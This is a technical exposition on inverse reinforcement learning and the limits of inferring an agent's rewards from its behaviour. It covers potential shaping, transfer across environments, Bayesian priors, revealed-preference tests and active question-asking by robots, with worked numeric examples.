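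Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can enter a corridor, which gives no reward on the first step and 10 on the second, or take another option that gives a reward of 6 immediately. The corridor is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent prefers it. Now give the corridor a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. Entering the corridor then gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the second step gives 10 − 5 = 5. The corridor is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, so the agent still prefers it.

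| Potential of the corridor | Reward for entering | Reward on the second step | Value of the corridor at discount 0.9 | Value at discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true rewards) | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With a potential of 10, the agent seems to enjoy walking into the corridor and not to care what is at the end. This is the short-sighted agent that results from setting v to zero, except that the corridor's entry reward and the rival's reward are both shifted by the same amount. All three rows predict the same behaviour at a discount of 0.9, however long the observer watches.

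Next-state redistribution, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, changes the rewards for an action's possible results in any way that preserves their expected value. Suppose an agent can either press a button that flips a fair coin or take a guaranteed reward of 4. It may value heads at 10 and tails at 0, heads at 0 and tails at 10, or both at 5. The button is worth 5 in each case, so the agent makes the same choice. The observer can also assign any reward to a result that never happens, such as the coin landing on its edge.

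Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent is Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy and its beta is known, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if potential shaping and next-state redistribution turn one into the other. Knowing the agent's full policy therefore determines its reward function up to these two operations.

The ambiguity does not affect comparisons between policies while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate also show that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Any reward function that fits a noisy agent's policy therefore ranks all policies as the true reward function does, including policies the agent would never follow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reaches a matching result,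 that all the reward functions that fit give the same difference in value between any two policies as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed. In the corridor example, the difference between the corridor and the rival is 3 in every row at a discount of 0.9, so the short-sighted agent's habits are as useful as the true reward function for comparing policies in that environment.

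### How economists choose one answer

Economists face the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models, such as John Rust's, which describe sequential choices. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that even complete data on choices cannot determine the rewards in these models unless the researcher first fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the agent's unobserved reasons, and the reward of a reference action.

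The usual remedy is a normalisation, an extra condition that only one of the fitting reward functions satisfies. For example, Rust's model of when to replace an engine sets the reward of one action to zero. Researchers often choose doing nothing or leaving the situation as that action. Setting its reward to zero in every state gives one equation for each free number v(s), and the equations have exactly one solution when the discount factor is below 1.

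The anchor is an assumption about the agent's values that its choices cannot test. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also turn back after the first step, and the observer sets the reward for turning back at 0. If the true reward is 5, this normalisation amounts to giving the corridor a potential of 5. The observer will conclude that the reward is 4.5 for entering and 5 for the second step, and no behaviour at a discount of 0.9 will contradict this.

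*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows other conditions, such as fixing the average reward of the actions in each state. In one example, from medicine, a researcher may have separate records of how patients fared under standard care. The researcher can use the outcomes in these records to set the average reward in each state. This is a better basis than convention if the outcomes measured are the ones the decision-maker cares about.

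### When the discount or the environment changes

Choosing the wrong reward function matters when the observer uses it in a new situation. If the agent in the corridor example becomes less patient and discounts at 0.5, the corridor is worth 5 to it and it should take the 6. An observer who learnt the shaped rewards of 4.5 and 5 values the corridor at 7 and sends the agent down it, losing 1 by the agent's own standards. Cao and colleagues connect this to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model that only describes the current rules will mispredict the effects of a reform.

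Redistribution causes a similar failure when the transition probabilities change. If someone replaces the fair coin with one that lands heads 90% of the time, the button is worth 9 to an agent that wants heads and 1 to an agent that wants tails. The first should press it and the second should take the sure 4, but their behaviour with the fair coin doesn't distinguish them.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid where the floor is slippery, so that a move to the right is equally likely to land the agent directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for each of these results, while another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, so that the average is 1 under both. If both give the mirror-image results of a move to the left the same rewards with the signs reversed, they produce the same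 behaviour on the slippery floor. When the floor dries and every move goes straight, the first reward function leads the agent to go right and the second leads it to go left.

Their theorems use a measure of distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when two functions rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank policies in opposite orders. If the new environment has different transition probabilities, even in a single state, then whatever policy the observer saw in the old environment, the reward functions that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new one is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes. Both results hold however small the change is, and they cover perfect optimisers as well as both kinds of noisy agent.

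These statements describe the worst case, and a very small change in the environment causes errors only when the hidden rewards are very large. If the discount factor in the corridor example falls from 0.9 to 0.89, shaping can reverse the choice only if the corridor's potential is below −290. With a potential of −300, entering gives a reward of −270 and the second step gives 310. The corridor is still worth 9 at the old discount factor, but at the new one it seems to be worth 5.9, just below the rival, although its true value is 8.9. To make this mistake, an observer would have to believe in rewards about thirty times as large as any the agent really receives. The coin example is similar. If the chance of heads rises from 50% to 51%, an observer who has assigned −55 to heads and 65 to tails will wrongly avoid the button, but no pair of modest values averaging 5 will cause that mistake.

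For potential shaping, the error is easy to bound. If the observer learns the rewards at one discount factor and applies them at another, γ₂, the distortion in comparing a policy with any other from the same start comes from a sum of later potentials, multiplied by the difference between the discount factors. When no potential is larger than B in size, this sum shifts a policy's value by at most

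|γ₁ − γ₂| × B / (1 − γ₂)

where γ₁ is the discount factor at which the observer learnt the rewards. The division by 1 − γ₂ means that patient agents are more vulnerable. With potentials of up to 10, moving from 0.98 to 0.99 can shift a policy's value by as much as 10.

Large potentials are also less unusual than the −300 makes them seem. The short-sighted explanation, in which the agent likes its actions for their own sake, uses each state's long-run value as its potential. For an agent that earns 1 at every step with a discount factor of 0.99, that value is 100. An algorithm that looks for rewards for immediate actions can therefore end up with potentials far larger than any single reward, even though none of the rewards it produces looks strange.

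Skalse and Abate sketch a more probabilistic version of their analysis. If the true reward function very probably belongs to a limited set, such as functions with few non-zero rewards, and the algorithm searches that set, then a guarantee that holds within the set also holds with high probability overall. How much this helps depends on the set. In the corridor example, a preference for few non-zero rewards excludes the version with rewards of 4.5 and 5, but it doesn't distinguish a reward of 10 at the end of the corridor from a reward of 9 for entering it, so the observer has to choose between those two using a prior.

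### What a second environment adds

An observer can also watch an agent with the same rewards in a different environment. At a discount of 0.9, the agent's odds show that the corridor is worth 3 more than the rival. If the observer also sees the agent choose at a discount of 0.5, the odds show that the corridor is worth 1 less. Let x be the reward for entering, y the reward on the second step and z the rival's reward:

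x + 0.9y − z = 3

x + 0.5y − z = −1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4y = 4, so y is 10 and x is 6 less than z. The shaped rewards of 4.5 and 5 satisfy the first equation but not the second.

Cao and colleagues state the general condition. Suppose the two environments have discount factors γ and γ̃ and transition probabilities P and P̃. The observer asks which functions w and w̃ satisfy, for every state and action,

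w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

The left side is a change to the rewards that cannot be detected from behaviour in the first environment, and the right side is one that cannot be detected from behaviour in the second. If the equation holds only when w or w̃ is constant, the only change that is undetectable in both environments is adding the same constant to every reward. The two policies then determine the reward function up to that constant, which does not affect any choice. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations in 40 unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions' effects vary enough.

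The theorem requires the rewards to be the same in both environments. An observer who compares a patient person with an impatient one has to assume that they differ only in patience. If no reward function fits both policies, the observer learns that some assumption is false but can't tell which one.

The environments must also differ by enough to show in real data, because estimates from finite samples always contain some error. If the second discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.5, the two corridor equations differ by only 0.01y. An error of 0.05 in one of the measured differences would then change the estimate of y by 5, compared with 0.125 when the factor is 0.5. Cao and colleagues warn that the stability of their result depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how little a small error in the data changes the solution.

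The theorem also assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action, so pressing the button must be worth the same whichever coin it flips. That is false for an agent that wants heads. If the observer lets rewards depend on the result, seeing the agent with both coins does separate the reward for heads from the reward for tails. But potential shaping of such rewards leaves behaviour unchanged under all transition probabilities, so no number of new coins, mazes or floors will remove the ambiguity it creates while the discount factor stays the same. For the same reason, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in any new environment with that discount factor.

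A deadline can provide some of the information that a second environment would. On the last step, only a final payoff follows, so an observer who knows that payoff can infer the differences between immediate rewards from the odds. On earlier steps, the agent also considers where each action leads, so its choices reveal how the states compare. Cao and colleagues extend work by Kuno Kim and colleagues to give conditions under which this identifies the reward function up to a constant. For example, if moves are deterministic and the agent can stay where it starts and reach every state within d moves, any horizon of at least d + 1 steps is enough. The method fails if the agent has to alternate between two groups of states, because adding c to the rewards in the first group and subtracting c/γ from those in the second does not change its behaviour.

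### Choosing where to watch

If the observer can design the environments, even a perfect optimiser will reveal how much it values each state. Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability concerns only the units and the zero point, as when rewards are recorded in cents instead of dollars. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the agent never has to choose, in a given environment, between the things the observer wants to compare. Further experiments can remove this second kind of ambiguity.

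The algorithm first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs, with many pairs in each experiment. For every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The observer raises α if the agent gambles and lowers it if the agent stays. The value of α at which the agent switches determines the state's reward on a scale from the worst state to the best. Each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty for all states at once, so about 21 experiments are enough to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01.

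This observer is implausibly powerful because it can make any action lead anywhere. Amin and Singh also consider one that can only choose environments from a given set, such as mazes with different walls. In their example, an agent in one maze always takes the shortest route to square x. Square y may also be rewarding, but the agent's behaviour in this maze doesn't reveal that, because the agent would pass through y only when doing so adds no steps. In another maze, x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y. With a discount factor of 0.8, and assuming that the agent stays where it arrives, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, times as much as x.

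For such cases, they propose choosing each environment to maximize the number of remaining reward functions that the agent's response is guaranteed to rule out. They prove that this method needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They also simulated grids of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When the observer saw the full policy in only one maze, the best estimate from the many combinations of maze and settings they tried was still wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

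Amin, Nan Jiang and Singh later studied what they called repeated inverse reinforcement learning. They showed that an observer who chooses the tasks can identify the reward function, and they bounded the number of mistakes the observer makes when an adversary chooses the tasks. This summary comes from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the practical version of the problem. Its observer can switch easily between environments on a fixed list and tries to use as few demonstrations as possible, because each one takes an expert's time.

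For each environment, Villin and colleagues' method calculates how much the expert's policy would change if the reward function changed in a given direction. If the change is zero, as it is for potential shaping, demonstrations in that environment give no information about that direction. The observer first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then repeatedly picks the environment from which it has the most left to learn. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the loss from using the learnt rewards in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list.

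The experiments tested the method on simulated experts in sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. What each method had learnt after 100 demonstrations was then applied to 1,000 new environments. The results shown here are the worst losses, multiplied by 100. In the evenly varied sets, all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while the unevenly varied sets mixed similar environments with some that were unlike the rest.

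| How the observer learnt | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Rewards, cycling first and then choosing | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Rewards, cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Rewards, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows bear on the claim that a reward function is the most transferable description of a task. Rewards inferred from one environment did worse in new environments than copying what the expert had done. Rewards inferred from several did much better in the evenly varied sets, but in the unevenly varied sets much of the advantage depended on choosing the environments well.

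Some of the most informative environments were ones where the expert could not succeed. In a second experiment with 100 mazes, the method that chose mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100, and it often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. The simulated experts followed the assumed planner exactly, with a beta that the observer knew. A human expert might instead give up or look for a way to climb the wall, and the observer would need a different planner to interpret that.

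For environments not on the list, the guarantee includes a second term that doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. It comes from features of the reward function that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the old ones. If every maze has a locked room, the observer can watch the agent in all of the mazes and still not know whether it would want to go in.

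## The prior over utilities and the weight of a few observations

An observer who has never seen the locked room open can still guess whether the agent would want to go in, perhaps because most similar agents would. Such guesses make up the prior. The prior alone determines the conclusions about preferences that behaviour cannot reveal, and when observations are few, it also strongly affects the conclusions about all other preferences.

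### Three choices under other priors

In the running example, the observer gave H1 and H2 equal prior probabilities. Suppose the observer learns that nine in ten agents of this kind value the later good at 2, as in H2, and so lowers the prior for H1 to 0.1. The agent is still patient with a beta of 2, and each choice of the immediate good still multiplies the odds for H1 by about 7.4. The probability of H1 rises to 0.45 after one choice, 0.86 after two and 0.98 after three.

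After the first choice, an observer acting for the agent should hand over the later good, even though the agent has just turned it down. Out of 100 such agents, 10 prefer the good now (H1), and about 9 of them take it. The other 90 prefer the later good (H2), but about 11 of them take the good now by mistake. An agent seen taking the good now is therefore slightly more likely to have done so by mistake than to prefer it.

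If beta is 0.5, each choice multiplies the odds by only 1.65, and three choices bring the probability of H1 to 0.33. In general, n such choices add n times beta to the logarithm of the prior odds.

| Prior for H1 | After three choices, beta 2 | After three choices, beta 0.5 | Choices needed to reach 0.95, beta 2 | Choices needed to reach 0.95, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 2 | 6 |
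| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.004 | 5 | 20 |

An observer whose prior is too low by a factor of ten needs about one extra observation to make up for it if the agent is careful, and four or five if the agent is careless. This calculation treats each choice as separate evidence, however. If the agent decided once and then repeated itself out of habit, its three choices count as only one observation, and an observer who starts with a prior of 0.1 should raise that probability only to 0.45.

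More data cannot distinguish two utilities that give every action the same probability. Each observation multiplies the probabilities of both utilities by the same number, so their ratio stays the same as in the prior. Suppose an observer watches the agent that can press a button to flip a fair coin or accept a sure reward of 4. The observer gives a prior of 0.2 to the agent valuing heads at 10 and tails at 0, 0.1 to the reverse, and 0.7 to its valuing neither. If the agent presses the button hundreds of times, the probability of the third hypothesis falls to nearly zero, and the first two rise to about 2/3 and 1/3. An observer who then has to choose for the agent with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time will press the button. If the agent wants tails, this choice gives it 3 less on average than the sure reward.

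### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

An observer can compare two hypotheses by hand, but cannot list all 10²⁰ candidate reward functions for 20 states with ten possible reward levels each. Ramachandran and Amir made the calculation practical in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise its total reward, is not exploring, and does not change its policy over time. The likelihood of the whole record is then the product of the likelihoods of the individual actions, which they take from the Boltzmann-rational model.

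Their algorithm explores the posterior by a random walk. It starts from an arbitrary reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change. If the changed function has a higher posterior probability, the algorithm moves to it. If the probability is lower, say a third as high, it moves only a third of the time. In the long run the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the list of functions visited is a sample from the posterior. The walk uses only ratios of probabilities, so the observer doesn't have to add up the probabilities of all the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior over a small enough range, the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of states.

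They also prove that an observer who wants to act well on average can choose the policy that is best for the average reward function in the posterior, because that policy has the lowest expected regret. This holds because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards.

The method leaves the choice of prior to the user, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest several:

- A uniform prior treats all rewards between a minimum and a maximum as equally likely, for an observer who knows nothing else.
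- Gaussian and Laplacian priors are centred on zero, for problems where most states matter little. The Laplacian has a sharper peak at zero, and its most probable answers tend to have few non-zero rewards.
- A Beta prior puts most of its weight near the two ends of the range, for tasks with a few valuable goal states and many worthless ones.
- An Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, links the rewards of neighbouring states. In an adventure game, for instance, it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

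An algorithm can have an implicit prior. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the same answer as choosing the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) likewise recast most of the earlier algorithms as searches for the most probable reward function.

The corridor from the previous section shows how much the prior's shape can matter. The true rewards are x = 0 for entering and y = 10 on the second step, the discount factor is 0.9, and the rival option gives 6. Suppose the observer knows the rival's reward and has watched long enough to be sure that the corridor is worth 9. Any pair of rewards with x + 0.9y = 9 fits, so the prior determines which pair the observer infers.

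| Prior for each reward | Estimate for entering | Estimate for the second step | Implied value of the corridor at discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 (average) | 5.0 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Gaussian (average) | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Laplacian (most probable) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The true rewards | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If the agent becomes impatient and discounts at 0.5, it should take the 6, but the rewards inferred under all three priors would lead it down the corridor. The Laplacian prior does worst because it favours rewards that are small as well as few. With discounting, a reward on the second step has to be larger than one on the first to have the same effect, so the prior favours explanations in which the agent values the first step for its own sake.

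The observer doesn't know that corridors usually lead to something, but could learn this by first studying other agents and other tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, build priors that link several tasks or several experts, so that what the observer learns about one carries over to the next. The observer must still make an assumption, but now it is about how alike the agents are.

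### What a uniform prior assumes

A uniform prior can favor one conclusion over another, depending on which quantity it is uniform over. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a good now, worth 1, and a good later. The observer thinks the later good is worth between 1/4 and 4 and treats every value in that range as equally likely. Only a fifth of the range lies below 1, so the prior probability that the agent prefers the good now is 0.2.

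A second observer uses an exchange rate, the number of units of the later good that would be worth one unit of the good now. This rate again lies between 1/4 and 4, and the observer also treats every value as equally likely. Values above 1 favour the good now, and they make up four fifths of the range. The two observers consider the same set of utilities, and each has tried to be neutral.

| | Uniform over the later good's worth | Uniform over the exchange rate |
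|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After one choice of the good now | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| After three choices of the good now | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The figures are the probabilities that the agent prefers the good now, for a patient agent with a beta of 2. After three choices, the observers' probabilities are close, though the first observer still has six times as much doubt as the second.

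Robotics has a similar convention. Researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a person or the tilt of a cup, and use a uniform prior over all weight vectors of length at most 1. In many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so with eight features, 57% of the prior falls on vectors longer than 0.9. Since the vector's length multiplies beta, most of the prior probability is on the person caring about the task nearly as much as the model allows.

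### Utilities that the observer left out

If the observer gives a utility a prior of zero, its posterior is also zero, whatever the agent does. Failing to think of a utility has the same effect as rejecting it.

Suppose the agent values both goods at 1 and so takes each half the time, while the observer considers only H1 and H2. Each choice of the later good cancels one choice of the immediate good, so after 100 choices the odds depend only on how many more times the agent took one good than the other. An even split leaves the observer undecided, but it happens only 8% of the time. Even a split of 51 to 49 gives one hypothesis a probability of 0.98, so in the other 92% of cases the observer ends up at least 98% sure of a false hypothesis. If the observer had included indifference with a prior of one in a million, an ordinary run of 100 choices would have made the observer nearly certain that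 the agent was indifferent.

The same applies to features. If a robot learning to carry coffee has no feature for the distance to a laptop, no demonstration can teach it that laptops matter. When the person demonstrating the task steers around the laptop, the robot will attribute the detour to a feature it does have.

Almost any behaviour fits some utility in a very flexible set, so finding one that fits is only weak evidence of the agent's values. Economists have quantified how weak. This limits the obvious remedy of considering as many utilities as possible.

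### How many purchases expose a random chooser

Tests of revealed preference check whether any reasonable utility function could explain a record of purchases, without using a prior or a rule for noisy choice. Suppose a shopper spends 10 euros a week. In the first week, apples cost 1 euro and loaves 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only 8 euros. The shopper therefore chose each basket over the other when the other was cheaper, and no reasonable utility function can explain both choices.

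The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids cycles of this kind through any number of baskets. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe Afriat's theorem as showing that the axiom is the only consequence of maximising utility, meaning that some well-behaved utility function explains any record without such a cycle. The theorem assumes that the shopper always wants more of something, which excludes constant utilities. It also shows that any record that satisfies the axiom fits a utility function with diminishing returns, so a finite set of purchases cannot test for diminishing returns separately.

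Someone who shops at random may also pass. In the example, a random basket from the first week's budget has a one in three chance of being affordable in the second week, and a random basket from the second week's budget has the same chance of being affordable in the first. The record fails only if both happen, so 8 in 9 random shoppers pass. A pass therefore raises the odds that the shopper is maximising utility rather than choosing at random by a factor of only 1.125, which is a far smaller change than a single choice produced in the running example.

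In *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, Bronars (1987) turned this idea into a standard measure. A computer simulates shoppers who pick points at random on their budget lines, and the power of the test is the share of them that fail it. In *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) applied the measure to two experiments, one in which people divided money between themselves and someone else, and another in which they traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it.

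| | Dividing money | Choosing gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Random choosers who fail | 75% | 91% |
| Real people who fail | 9% | 44% |
| Random choosers who fail by more than a 5% loss of efficiency | 59% | 80% |
| Real people who fail by more than a 5% loss of efficiency | 2% | 14% |

People are clearly more consistent than chance in both experiments. Even so, passing the first test raises the odds of maximisation over random choice by a factor of only four. Overlooking small errors is fair to real people, but it also lets more random choosers pass.

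Random choice is also a rather artificial standard of comparison. Andreoni and colleagues point out that if the budget lines cross in a region where hardly anyone chooses, the test will catch random choosers but miss inconsistent people. They suggest building artificial subjects from the choices that real subjects made. In one example with two budgets, about 12% of random choosers fail, compared with 25% or none of the artificial subjects, depending on where the real choices lie. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, shift the burden of proof by presuming that the consumer is choosing at random until the data show otherwise.

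Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for a fixed number of observations, the share of random choosers who pass a consistency test approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A shopper fails the test when their choices form a cycle, which requires them at some point to concentrate spending on goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. Random spending across many goods almost never does this, because it is spread out enough for the price differences to cancel.

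The effect is large for realistic numbers of goods and observations. Crawford and Tian matched the spread of prices in their simulations to nearly a million grocery purchases in Denver. With ten observations, more than 90% of random choosers pass the test once there are nine goods. With fifty observations, 95% pass at 20 goods. Stronger assumptions about utility make the test harder for random choosers to pass. With 24 goods and ten observations, practically all of them pass, but only 0.5% pass if the observer assumes that the goods fall into six groups of four and that total utility is the sum of the groups' utilities. This assumption rules out many utilities in advance, much as an informative prior would, so a shopper whose choices are consistent may still fail.

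### How fast the error falls

Choices that pass such a test are still consistent with a whole family of utilities. A few choices can show which good the agent prefers, but to learn how much more the agent values it, the observer needs a model of noisy choice and considerably more data. In the running example, suppose that beta is 2 and the true difference in utility between the goods, which the observer does not know, is 1. The typical error of an estimate from n choices is then about 1.54 divided by the square root of n. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 240 choices, and halving it to 0.05 takes four times as many. If the observer has seen only three choices, all of the same good, the best-fitting difference is infinite, and only a prior or a limit on the range makes the estimate finite.

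Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error falls at the same rate for sequential behaviour, in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of complete demonstrations. Earlier guarantees about how well the learnt rewards reproduce the expert's behaviour improved only with the square root of n. When the environment is deterministic and the model is right, the squared error is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by n, and they prove that no method can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

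The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- The observer knows the environment and compares the demonstrations with the behaviour of a maximum-causal-entropy agent whose beta is fixed in advance.
- The demonstrations are independent of one another.
- Every change in the weights changes the agent's behaviour at least a little.

The last of these sets aside the rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart. It also affects what the result means in practice, because the error measure gives little weight to features that barely influence behaviour. An observer can have a small error by this measure and still be far off about a feature that the demonstrations hardly exercised.

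Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not require the expert to have a reward function of the assumed form. If it doesn't, the estimate settles, at the same rate, on the reward function in the set whose behaviour is closest to the expert's. The estimates therefore become stable whether the model is right or wrong.

### When the observer has seen enough

An observer who has to act needs to know how much worse its decisions could be because of the remaining uncertainty. Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum used the posterior from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to bound regret. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses this kind of bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations.

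The robot chooses the policy it would follow if it had to act now. It draws many reward functions from the posterior and calculates the policy's regret under each one, on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is acting at random. It sorts the results and takes one somewhat above the 95th percentile, to allow for sampling error. If this figure is below a limit the user has set, such as 0.1, the robot stops. With fewer than 59 samples, even the highest result cannot provide a 95% bound with 95% confidence.

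In the running example, this rule means waiting until one hypothesis has a probability of at least 0.95, so the table of priors also gives the stopping times. With a beta of 2, the observer who started at 0.5 stops after two choices of the good now, and the one who started at 0.1 stops after three. If both assume a beta of 2 when the true value is 0.5, they stop after the same number of choices, with far less evidence than they think they have.

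Trinh and colleagues tested the bounds in small grids of 25 squares with four kinds of terrain. Each demonstration was the best action in one randomly chosen square. The bounds on regret fell close to zero within five or six demonstrations, and in almost all the grids they were at least as high as the true regret. The bounds assume that the planner and the set of possible rewards are correct, and the test conditions were favorable because the simulated teacher never made mistakes and the robot's features included everything that mattered.

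### Choosing the next question

An observer who has not seen enough can sometimes choose what to see next. A common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain. For each question, the observer works out how uncertain the posterior would be after each possible answer, averages these uncertainties weighted by the probability of each answer, and picks the question with the lowest average. Information gain is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

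With equal priors on H1 and H2 and a beta of 2, asking the agent to choose between the good now and the good later yields 0.47 bits of information on average. If two units are worth twice as much as one, offering two units of the good now against one later yields 0.26 bits, because under H2 the agent would be indifferent and its answer would be mostly noise. Offering the good now against nothing yields no information, since both hypotheses predict the same answer.

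Adapting the questions to earlier answers by some other rule can make the test worse at detecting random choice. Crawford and Tian examined a design from experimental economics in which each new budget is just enough to buy the previous basket. With ten goods and 20 observations, 97% of random choosers passed, compared with 77% when the budgets did not depend on earlier choices.

Information gain also depends on the prior, which is a problem if the prior comes from poor demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances, either because they do not care about the laptop or because they are too busy to attend to it. In the paper's model, each feature has its own beta, which multiplies the feature's weight,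 so the robot cannot tell indifference (a weight of zero) from inattention (a beta of zero) from the demonstrations alone.

The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and compares each feature's variation with simulations in which the demonstrator does or does not care about it. A language model supplies the prior about which features are likely to matter in the task, so the robot doesn't ask about irrelevant ones, such as a nearby apple. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

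In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues compared three ways of asking for three more demonstrations. When the robot named the neglected feature, the quality of the behaviour it then chose rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality fell by 0.018 when the robot asked without guidance, and by 0.016 when it first acted out what it had learnt. Part of the improvement may have come from the robot treating the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the feature it had named. The researchers had also told the participants to care about all four features and made sure that the robot named the right one. The experiment therefore shows that a hint helps inattentive people, but it does not test whether the robot can recognise when someone does not care about a feature.

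*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with simple comparisons, in which the robot shows two ways of moving and the person picks one. Before asking anything, the robot rewrites its prior. It keeps what it learnt about the features that the person demonstrated well, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which leads it to ask about the neglected features because it is uncertain about them. A robot that keeps the original posterior wastes its first questions undoing false conclusions.

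In simulation, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the rewritten prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and started from a worse position. When there was only one neglected feature, telling the simulated person to attend only to it helped at first, but performance later declined. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature but not how to weigh it against the others.

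Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two tasks under four conditions. The rewritten prior and the explanation of what to attend to each improved the learnt rewards, and combining them helped more than their separate gains would suggest. Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of neglected features throughout. They also told the participants what the task required and showed them examples of good behaviour, then scored the robot against the reward function behind those examples. This makes the result easy to measure, but the values the robot recovered were those the researchers had assigned. One participant who had to focus on a single feature was unsure how much priority to give it over the others, and another preferred to balance the features personally.

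## What particular mistakes about the agent do to the inferred values

The robot in those experiments knew which features people had neglected. An observer who instead has the wrong model of how the agent plans can only become more certain of a false utility as it collects more choices.

### Where the estimate settles

Suppose that H2 is true in the running example, so the good now is worth 1 to the agent and the good later is worth 2. The agent weights the later good by 0.3, so it counts as 0.6. With a beta of 2, the agent takes the good now 69% of the time. The observer wrongly assumes that the agent is patient, so each choice of the good now adds 2 to the log odds for H1, and each choice of the later good subtracts 2. On average, a choice adds 0.76. After thirty choices, the odds are typically about eight billion to one in favour of H1, the false hypothesis. The odds favour H2 in fewer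 than one run in a hundred.

If the agent were patient, it would take the good now 88% of the time under H1 and 12% of the time under H2. The real figure, 69%, is closer to 88%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this closeness as the average amount by which the data's log-probability is lower under a hypothesis than under the true process. It is 0.13 for H1 and 0.89 for H2, and the difference of 0.76 is the amount each choice adds, on average, to the log-odds in favor of H1.

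An observer who can assign any value to the later good does no better. The estimate settles on 0.6, because a patient agent who valued the later good at 0.6 would also take the immediate good 69% of the time. Observing more choices makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

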